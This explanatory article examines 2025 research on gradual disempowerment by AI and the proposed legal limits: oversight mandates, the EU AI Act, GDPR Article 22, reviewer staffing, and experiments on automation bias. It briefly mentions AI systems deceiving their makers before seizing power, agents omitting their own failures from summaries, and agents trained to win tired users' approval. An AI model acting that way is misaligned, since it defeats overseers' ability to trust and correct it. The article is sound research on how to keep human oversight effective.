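# Limits on AI autonomy and requirements for human participation proposed in 2025 research on gradual disempowerment

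## The argument of gradual disempowerment and the limits its authors recommend

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. The name comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released in January 2025. Most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk dealt with the danger that people might misuse AI, for instance to build biological weapons, or that an AI system with its own goals might abruptly seize power, perhaps after a period of deceiving its makers. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could instead lose control as companies, governments and audiences come to prefer AI to people for one task after another, until the institutions that used to need people no longer do.

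The paper mostly diagnoses a problem. It recommends some limits on AI, such as compulsory human oversight and restrictions on what AI may own, but leaves open how anyone would write or enforce them. The diagnosis still matters for judging the limits, because a rule can require human participation without preserving the human influence the authors worry about losing.

### Why institutions serve people at all

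The argument concerns societal systems, which are large structures such as the economy, the state and culture that respond to human action and in turn shape people's lives. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems are fairly well aligned with people today, meaning they mostly produce outcomes people want, for two reasons. One is explicit influence, which is deliberate steering through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their work, thought or consent. For example, a government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has to keep its population reasonably healthy, educated and peaceful, whether or not its ministers care about them, and an employer has to offer enough to get staff to come to work.

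Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has yet seen a society without it. Even the most murderous regimes of the past relied on people to run them, which left the people some leverage and meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

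Duvenaud makes a strong version of the claim. He argues that citizens have little direct control even over Western governments, and that those governments have treated people well for two or three centuries mainly because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth. If so, a country could keep all its elections and still lose most of what made its government responsive. But the argument depends heavily on this reading of history. Anyone who gives elections, unions and courts more of the credit will find the scenario less alarming, because those institutions could outlast the need for human labour.

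### What changes when AI does the work

Duvenaud doubts that comparative advantage, the standard reply to fears of mass unemployment, will help much in practice. He accepts the principle that even a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can still trade profitably by doing whatever they are least bad at, but he argues that employing someone has costs beyond the wage. Firms do not want to hire twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. Adults could end up in the same position, as slow and unreliable participants whose mistakes the machines then have to correct. Competition would push even employers who prefer humans to replace them. Duvenaud's example is surgery, where a hospital that insists on a human surgeon would look reckless once machines operate more safely.

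That example is awkward for the limits discussed below. A rule that requires a human would, in some fields, require a worse result.

The loss of implicit alignment would remove a practical reason for governments to educate citizens or share power with them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-funded governments. Duvenaud adds that if universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, were people's only income, they would get ahead by campaigning for a larger share of it. This would make politics more unstable and give governments a motive to shut their citizens out.

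The cultural part of the argument, which Duvenaud credits to Kulveit, is the hardest to state precisely. Ideas and customs spread by copying, and in the past, groups whose customs were harmful enough tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. This pressure against harmful customs has already weakened. AI systems that produce culture, talk to one another and take up a growing share of human conversation could allow customs to spread that do people no good.

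AI may also make existing problems worse. Many viewers regret the hours they spend on clickbait, and many producers know they are making it, but any producer who switches to something more worthwhile loses views. Giving each producer a faithful AI assistant would leave that incentive in place and would probably make the clickbait more effective.

Problems in one system then spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a society that tries to protect people's economic position through law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to lobby against the law and try to change the attitudes, and each success gives them more money for the next attempt. The example also applies to the authors' recommendations, because every limit on AI is an attempt to use state power to protect human influence, and so depends on people still having enough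 influence over the state.

The authors hold that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its developer or user wants, is not enough to prevent this outcome. Duvenaud calls good advice from such systems the biggest reason for hope, but sees two obstacles. People can all foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate against it, as happened before the First World War. Governments may also keep fully obedient AI for themselves and give citizens restricted versions that will not help them organise an effective protest.

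The mechanisms are individually plausible, and several have partial precedents. Nobody has measured how strong they are or shown that they would combine in the way the authors fear, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is one critique of such gradual scenarios. Duvenaud describes the research as the work of amateurs and has all but begged economists, historians and sociologists to do it better. The case for limits requires only a reasonable chance that institutions will treat people worse once they can do without them, so it could hold even if parts of the argument are wrong.

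### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. People are relatively disempowered when their share of wealth and influence shrinks, even if they live better than before. A family whose income triples while the economy grows a hundredfold is richer but can be outbid for almost anything scarce. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people can no longer secure what they need or protect what they have. In their final claim, the authors count this condition as an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone intended it. Humans would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and might be unable even to feed themselves.

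Relative decline can turn into absolute decline. Someone with a tiny share of a very rich economy may be comfortable for decades, but only as long as others respect that share. Duvenaud points out that the economy could keep growing quickly while people contribute nothing to its growth, so that one group's claim on it comes at another's expense.

Because of this distinction, policies with different aims should be judged by different results. A tax that pays for everyone's food and housing could prevent absolute deprivation for as long as it lasts, but human influence could still shrink. A rule against AI ownership is meant to protect the human share of influence.

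### What the authors recommend

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses into four kinds: measuring human influence, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning societal systems as a whole. Measurement is at an early stage. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, and that even defining what it means for a group to want something was proving hard. Strengthening human influence includes improving democratic processes and developing AI delegates that represent individual people. System-wide alignment is closer to a research question about how anyone could steer a civilisation of many interacting people, organisations and machines than to a policy.

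The authors propose the limits as preventive measures in section 6.3 of the full paper. They call for regulation that would mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in specific domains, and restrict AI ownership of assets or participation in markets. They also call for progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, both to redistribute resources to people and to subsidise human participation in key sectors. Finally, they recommend cultural norms that support human agency and discourage AI that is too autonomous or insufficiently accountable.

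These two bullet points on law and taxation contain six different measures:

- Oversight mandates would reserve certain decisions for review by a person who can understand, change or stop them.
- Domain limits would forbid or cap what AI systems may do without a human in a given field, such as weapons or medicine.
- Ownership limits would stop AI systems from holding property, shares or money in their own right.
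- Market limits would restrict the trading, contracting or bidding that AI agents do, whoever owns the proceeds. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction.)
- Taxation would take a rising share of the income that AI produces.
- Subsidised participation would pay to keep people in work that AI could do.

Each of the recommended measures can fail even if the others succeed. A country could ban AI ownership and still have AI agents making nearly every trade on behalf of human owners. It could tax AI heavily and spend the money on pensions without keeping anyone in a position of influence. The authors do not say which decisions are critical, which domains or sectors they have in mind, or how to tell AI-generated revenue from the rest of a company's income.

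Requiring institutions to employ people also does not by itself restore implicit alignment. Implicit alignment exists because institutions need people in practice, whereas a mandate creates only a legal need, which disappears if the legislature repeals it. A hospital has to listen to nurses it cannot operate without, but if it employs them only because of a subsidy, it mainly has to listen to whoever pays the subsidy. Legal requirements may still delay disempowerment, and some could make institutions depend on people in practice, for instance if only the human staff knew how to keep a service going during a failure.

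The authors regard limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps, because rules that sacrifice value give companies a reason to circumvent them and would need to be adopted internationally. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. In July 2025 they published a shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In its abstract, they call only for technical research and governance that address the incremental erosion of human influence, and name no particular limit.

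A stopgap could still be worth having. Duvenaud considers a mixed future most likely, in which people gradually lose touch with state institutions, much of the military is perhaps automated, and then a coup or some other fast loss of control follows. In that case, rules that kept people in armies and ministries for ten more years could matter a good deal, even if the rules would not have lasted for fifty.

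### A parallel diagnosis: *The Intelligence Curse*

The paper was one of several in 2025 to describe a slow loss of human control. In the most similar one, *The Intelligence Curse*, published in April, Drago and Laine (2025) argued that powerful AI would remove the incentive for states and companies to invest in ordinary people. They compared this to states that neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from natural resources.

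Drago and Laine put less emphasis on prohibitions. They would rather build technology that keeps people economically useful and spreads control of AI widely, defend against AI-enabled catastrophes, and strengthen democratic institutions. They do want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so the two works overlap on ownership. They also admit that augmenting human workers will not hold off replacement forever.

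Their approach is attractive because it tries to preserve a practical need for humans, which a mandate cannot create. Its weakness is that if AI becomes better than an AI-assisted human at most jobs, that need goes away and only the rules remain. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience as possibly the hardest AI doom scenario to stop.

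### Four tests for a working limit

Endorsing human oversight in general is easy. Whether any of the six measures could work as a rule depends on four more specific questions.

A rule should be defined clearly enough that two inspectors looking at the same company would agree on whether it applies. The term "critical decision" is not yet that clear. A refused loan may be critical to the applicant but trivial to the bank, and ten thousand small refusals by the same software may matter more than one large one.

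Some breaches would be hard to detect. An inspector can easily check that a person signed a form, but it is hard, and sometimes close to impossible, to check that the person read it, understood it and felt free to refuse. Ownership rules have a similar problem, because a register doesn't show whether the listed owner is a nominee who formally holds the asset while someone or something else makes the decisions.

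Human involvement can make a service slower, more expensive or less accurate, and the loss may fall on a company's shareholders, its customers, taxpayers or, in the surgical example, a patient. Who bears the loss affects whether the rule is fair and helps predict how long it will last. A few firms with good lobbyists will organise against a rule if the loss falls on them, while millions of customers who share it may not notice for years.

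These measures may preserve only the appearance of human influence. A company could comply with three of them by employing a reviewer who approves four hundred files a shift, registering its assets in a human's name and accepting a subsidy for its remaining staff, yet people might have no more say over its conduct than before. One test of explicit influence is whether a human refusal changes what happens next. For implicit alignment, the test is whether the company would have any trouble operating if all of those people stayed at home.

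## Mandated human oversight: defining critical decisions and the reviewer's duty

A law that requires human oversight of critical decisions has to define which decisions are critical and what the reviewer must be able to do. Kulveit and colleagues specify neither. European lawmakers have drafted provisions on both, and these can serve as a starting point, though they were written for narrower purposes than preventing gradual disempowerment.

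### Which decisions are critical

The simplest way to define critical decisions is with a list. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which it identifies by type of product and by use. The uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Two inspectors are likely to agree on what a list covers, because it is clear, for example, whether an employer uses software to choose between job applicants.

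But such lists leave some decisions out, and legislators change what they cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a product's safety component. Software that serves only purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This is sensible in a safety law, but in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, efficiency and convenience are the main reasons institutions hand work to AI. Lists also tend to name decisions about individual people and are less likely to cover a company's choice of suppliers, a ministry's first draft of a regulation or a news site's choice of lead story.

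A legislature could instead set a threshold, such as any decision worth more than €100,000 or affecting more than 10,000 people. This would cover uses that nobody thought to list. But a money threshold is crude because the same sum matters far more to some people than to others, and a threshold based on the number of people affected depends on what counts as one decision. A lender could count 10,000 automated loan refusals as 10,000 small decisions, even though they all result from one earlier choice of the score below which the software refuses a loan. A statute could treat setting that cut-off as the critical decision and require a person to make it. This would take far less work than reviewing every file and might give that person more influence.

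Irreversibility is the most intuitive test of whether a decision is critical. Nobody can undo a missile strike, the demolition of a house or the deletion of an archive, so a human has to catch the mistake beforehand. In other cases, it is less clear what counts as reversible. For example, an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, but by then someone else may have the job.

The bigger problem with the irreversibility test is that many steps, each easy to reverse, can add up to a change that is hard to reverse. A bank that hands decisions on one type of loan to software can take them back the next month. After ten years of such steps, it may have no loan officers left and nobody who remembers how to do the work, so it would have to rebuild that expertise before it could take all the decisions back.

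Lists and thresholds can also miss the gradual loss of human influence, because they are usually applied to one decision at a time. A country could put a competent human in charge of every decision on a well-made list and still not prevent most of that loss.

To cover the combined effect of many AI decisions, an oversight mandate would need some measure of their total. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. They propose these as indicators, but a legislature could use them to trigger legal duties. For example, once software made more than half of an agency's decisions of a given kind, the law could require named officials to set the criteria, review a sample of cases and keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

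"Major" is as vague as "critical", and this kind of trigger can miss automation that grows across an industry without any one company crossing the threshold. If forty banks each automated a small part of their lending with the same supplier's model, the model could influence who gets credit across the country while every bank stayed below the threshold. A regulator would have to count decisions at the supplier to detect this, but the supplier might argue that it only provides information and doesn't make the decisions.

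### Who makes the decision

The EU's highest court has already rejected that reply in a case about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The drafters gave the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. They wanted to protect people from losing a loan or a job because of an inaccurate or discriminatory profile they could not challenge.

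An obvious way around the word "solely" is to have an employee press the final button. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

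The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU, saw that this argument could leave people without protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision, and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the judgment, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore fell under Article 22 even though people at the bank formally made the decision.

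This is probably the most useful idea in European law for anyone drafting an oversight mandate. Under it, a regulator looks at who or what settles the outcome in practice, regardless of who signs the decision. A regulator could also use it to treat the supplier of a widely used model as a decision-maker. But the ruling doesn't specify a threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous, since careful loan officers might refuse almost everyone with a poor score because the scores are good. Distinguishing justified agreement from deference requires experiments on reviewers.

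Article 22 also has wide exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract or the customer explicitly consents. Legislatures may authorise full automation with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

Those terms are reasonable for an individual right but poorly suited to a collective problem. If every applicant consents to get a faster answer, a whole industry can stop using human decision-makers without breaching the article. Each applicant would have chosen freely, but none could have preserved human decision-making across the industry by refusing alone. A law meant to preserve human influence over lending would need a requirement that customers cannot waive.

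Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seemed to resist the change. A compromise text circulating among them by March 2026 appeared to drop it, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October 2026 White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had agreed a common position, which they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

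### Approval, monitoring and review afterwards

A human can approve an action before it happens, monitor a system they have the power to stop, or review the result afterwards. These forms of oversight differ mainly in what happens if the human does nothing.

Under prior approval, the system cannot act until a person agrees. A negligent reviewer causes delay, and an overworked one creates a queue that managers will notice. Prior approval is the only form of oversight that suits irreversible actions, but it is also the most expensive. Under monitoring, the system carries on unless someone intervenes, so inattention lets mistakes through. Monitoring can work for a chemical plant where problems develop over minutes, but not for software that completes a thousand trades before the supervisor has read the first.

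When review comes after a decision, the decision stands unless someone challenges it or an auditor happens to select it. The right to human intervention under Article 22 usually works this way. Such review takes little staff time, partly because many people never complain. Those who lose the most from a wrong decision may be the least able to contest it.

A statute that requires only "human oversight" lets the regulated organisation choose the form of oversight, and it will usually prefer the cheapest. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) argues that an institution using AI in a consequential decision must specify who reviews the output and who can override it. It adds that AI agents can take several steps and change an outside system before anyone looks, and that existing policies often don't directly address who has authority over the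 agents and when someone should intervene.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that tries to fill this gap. The report concedes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and calls instead for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's government framework lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Combining several tests covers more cases than any one of them alone, and the trigger for unusual behaviour can catch cases that legislators did not foresee.

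The Singapore principle is less suitable as a safeguard for human influence because it allows organisations to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense for safety, since checking a system that is almost never wrong achieves little. But it also means that human involvement shrinks as AI becomes good enough to replace people, which is the process a law against gradual disempowerment would be meant to slow.

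The principle also allows AI-assisted oversight, which is unavoidable when an agent's log runs to thousands of pages. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the same practice in government, where AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. A reviewer who reads only an AI summary of an AI decision has to trust one system to check the other. A statute would need to specify whether this counts as human oversight, and perhaps require reviewers to work through some cases from the original documents.

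The contributors designed the principle for agents that malfunction or that someone has misused or compromised, not for the slow loss of human influence. They acknowledge that satisfying all their principles would not rule out risks that spread through societal systems to people who have nothing to do with the agent.

### What the reviewer needs

Article 14 of the AI Act describes the reviewer in more detail than Article 22 does. Lawmakers wrote it to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from high-risk systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must supply it in a form that lets a human overseer do five things:

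- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

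These provisions make oversight possible without ensuring that it happens. Even if a system has a clear display and a working stop button, the reviewer may have only forty seconds per case and a manager who dislikes delays. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research for four conditions of effective oversight: knowledge of the system, power to intervene, self-control and the right intentions. Fatigue or threats can undermine self-control, and poor working conditions can reduce motivation. Most of these dangers come from the employer rather than the software, so good design cannot remove them.

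Five practical conditions are easier to write into a statute and inspect. The last column of the table shows how a law concerned with human influence could go beyond the AI Act.

| The reviewer needs | The AI Act's provision | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A system whose limits and output the overseer can understand | Access to the original file as well as any AI summary |
| Time | No minimum | A cap on cases per reviewer |
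| Competence | Competent and trained overseers | Regular practice at deciding cases without AI |
| Power to refuse | Ability to override the output or stop the system | No irreversible action until a person agrees |
| Protection for refusing | None in Article 14 | A ban on penalising refusals or setting targets for them |

Protecting reviewers from retaliation may matter most for gradual disempowerment. People have had leverage over even brutal regimes partly because soldiers and officials could refuse orders. A reviewer who risks a bad appraisal for every override has little of that power, even if the interface allows overrides. Reviewers also often have to justify the delay when they reject a good output, but can blame the machine when they approve a bad one. A law could require short written reasons for both approvals and rejections, or make employers prove that they did not dismiss a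 reviewer for refusing to approve an output.

One argument against protecting reviewers too much is that a reviewer whom nobody can discipline may be lazy, prejudiced or corrupt, and the person affected by the decision would suffer for it. The usual answer is a second reviewer. Article 14 already requires one for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the most exact rule in the article, because an inspector can count the confirmations. But it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a citizen may most need an official who can refuse in those areas.

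Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union postponed it in the July 2026 amendments, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool for years without having to comply. The amendments also weakened a general duty on companies, which now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

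### How many reviewers a mandate requires

The lack of a rule on review time has the largest practical effect. If an agency makes 200,000 decisions a month that the law requires a human to review, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the agency needs 50,000 hours of review a month. A reviewer who spends 130 hours a month on cases can handle 520, so the agency needs about 385 reviewers. At 30 seconds per case, it needs 1,667 hours and about 13 reviewers, each handling more than 15,000 cases a month.

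A law that does not specify a review time permits either arrangement. Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the risk, and the agency could argue that 30 seconds is enough for a €40 payment. If a reviewer costs €60,000 a year, the longer review costs about €23 million and the shorter one €780,000, so few finance ministries would choose the longer one. With the shorter review, the agency could still truthfully report that a human had reviewed every decision.

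If the law set a 15-minute minimum for each review and AI allowed the agency to make ten times as many decisions, the agency would need about 3,850 reviewers. The rule would then slow automation and give the agency a strong reason to lobby for its repeal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for close human oversight. The staffing estimate supports them, at least for reviewing every case.

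A reviewer can also easily meet a minimum time without reviewing properly, by leaving a file open for 15 minutes and reading something else. Many cases need less time than that. A regulator could more easily check a cap on each reviewer's monthly caseload, by comparing it with the payroll, and a cap would let reviewers spend more time on difficult files.

The agency could also review fewer cases. If it refuses one claim in ten and reviews only those 20,000 refusals, at 15 minutes each, it needs about 39 reviewers. This protects claimants from wrongful refusals but would miss software that approves too many claims. Alternatively, the 13 reviewers who would otherwise glance at every file could carefully study a random sample of about 6,800, or 3.4 percent of the total. No human would look at most claimants' cases, but the reviewers might learn enough to tell the agency that its criteria were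 wrong. That would help preserve human influence only if the law also gave the reviewers the power to have the criteria changed.

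## Whether human reviewers change outcomes, and how a regulator could test it

Laws that require human oversight assume that people can catch a machine's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that give a person some control over government algorithms, such as the risk scores some American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Green concluded that, according to most research, people could not reliably perform the oversight these policies required. The policies also made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and then blame a junior official when something went wrong.

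Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before using an algorithm. Since then, researchers have run many more experiments on how people respond to AI advice, and the results vary a good deal with the task and the reviewer.

### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. Each participant saw recommendations from an AI model that was right 75 percent of the time. On average, participants accepted about 61 percent of the wrong recommendations and overrode about 28 percent of the right ones. Their final answers were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI alone.

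Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology, who answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 errors after seeing the AI's answer and abandoned 23 correct answers. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they did not adopt its answer about 36 percent of the time.

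The physicians' resistance to bad advice depended heavily on the citations. When a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no cited source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, but the gap is worrying because a conscientious reviewer should read the sources.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse when they were given wrong suggestions. The researchers showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced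 radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

Other studies of experts are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists lost accuracy after seeing AI advice in only 0.6 percent of observations. That percentage counts every case, including the many where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the share of wrong advice that reviewers accept. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of undue deference and four without. The four without it all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Experiments on amateurs therefore probably exaggerate how often competent professionals would defer, though the radiologists' results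 show that experts can also defer too much.

### Whether explanations, training and incentives help

Explanations seem to make people more willing to agree with a machine without making them better at spotting its errors. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from about 70 to 75 percent but did not detectably change how often participants caught wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. This lowered the share of wrong recommendations they caught from 42 to 36 percent. Participants were more trusting when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy.

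The evidence on training is mixed. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the rest after statistical adjustment. The training did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no comparison group of untrained physicians.

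*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Cadets were still better at resisting wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but people who choose a military academy may differ from civilians in ways unrelated to its courses.

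Warnings about particular cases look more promising than general training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice on that case was likely to be. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But three other AI models generated the traffic light, so the physicians caught more errors partly by deferring to those models.

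In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants made fewer corrections when each one required extra work, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. In one experiment with 853 people in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), having money at stake did make participants with AI advice more likely to answer correctly. There is less evidence on accountability, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, lists it with task and interface among the factors that appear to affect deference.

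Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else they measured, and that sceptics caught more errors. An employer who wants few interruptions could therefore hire people who are enthusiastic about AI and still meet every requirement on training and staffing.

### Why overseeing agents may be harder

In most of these experiments, the reviewer checked one recommendation at a time. Overseeing agents that take many steps is harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents hinders oversight, and that using them for long periods weakens the skills people need to oversee them.

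Someone using an agent is trying to get their own work done while checking whether each step is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly interrupts to ask for permission. Users get tired and start approving requests without paying attention. The agent usually presents its proposal before the user has formed a view, so the user tends to start from the agent's answer. Summaries save time, but the agent may leave its own failures out of them.

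The longer-term part of the argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare emergency when a person must take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that are better at getting their approval.

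Their remedies fall to both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could:

- make reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's proposal
- group related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together
- block consequential actions until someone has verified them

Employers could schedule breaks and rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. They could also keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review.

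This position paper reports no new experiments. Many existing experiments support its claim that people defer to bad advice. The evidence for its other claim, that months of using agents damages judgement, is more tentative and includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise.

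Requiring reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's answer is probably worthwhile, but the dermatology experiment suggests its limits. All the physicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they still gave up most of their right answers when a source seemed to support the AI's answer.

### How much review corrects

How much review helps depends on how often the AI is wrong and how alert the reviewer is. If a share *e* of recommendations is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, review corrects *e* × *c* of all decisions. With *e* at 5 percent and *c* at 60 percent, it corrects 3 percent.

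Reviewers also spoil some good decisions. If they wrongly overturn a share *s* of the correct recommendations, the net gain is:

*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*

With these error and catch rates, an agency that receives 200,000 recommendations a month would correct 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong ones. If its reviewers also spoiled 2 percent of the 190,000 correct ones, they would introduce 3,800 new errors, for a net gain of 2,200 correct decisions, or 1.1 percent of the total. If they spoiled more than about 3.2 percent of the correct ones, review would make the agency less accurate. In the used-car experiment, where *e* was 25 percent, participants corrected 9.7 percent of all decisions and spoiled 20.8 percent.

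The formula gives every error the same weight, though errors seldom do equal harm. Wrongly refusing someone's disability benefit may do much more harm than wrongly paying it for a month, and a legislature could reasonably accept some wrong payments to prevent a wrong refusal. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who spots a wrong recommendation replaces it with the right one.

As AI improves, human review becomes harder to justify by the errors it corrects. If only 1 percent of recommendations were wrong and reviewers still caught 60 percent of them, review would correct 0.6 percent of decisions. Reviewers would cancel that gain if they changed just over 0.6 percent of the correct recommendations to wrong ones. They would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people deferred to wrong advice more often when a system was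 consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As with the Singapore principle, the case for human review would then be weakest when AI was best able to replace people.

### Correcting errors and keeping influence

A reviewer can catch every error and still have no say over the institution's goals. Suppose a city's software ranks families for public housing by how likely they are to pay rent reliably. A caseworker who notices that it has misread a payslip might move that family up the list, but cannot make the city rank families by need instead. Even perfect review would only help the city apply its chosen criterion more accurately.

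The formula can even count a reviewer's influence as a fault. If an official refuses to sign a lawful but cruel eviction, an auditor who checks the refusal against the rules will record that the official spoiled a good decision. Yet officials' ability to refuse is part of what has made governments depend on people's consent. A regulator that pushed *s* towards zero would make decisions more consistent but leave officials with less discretion.

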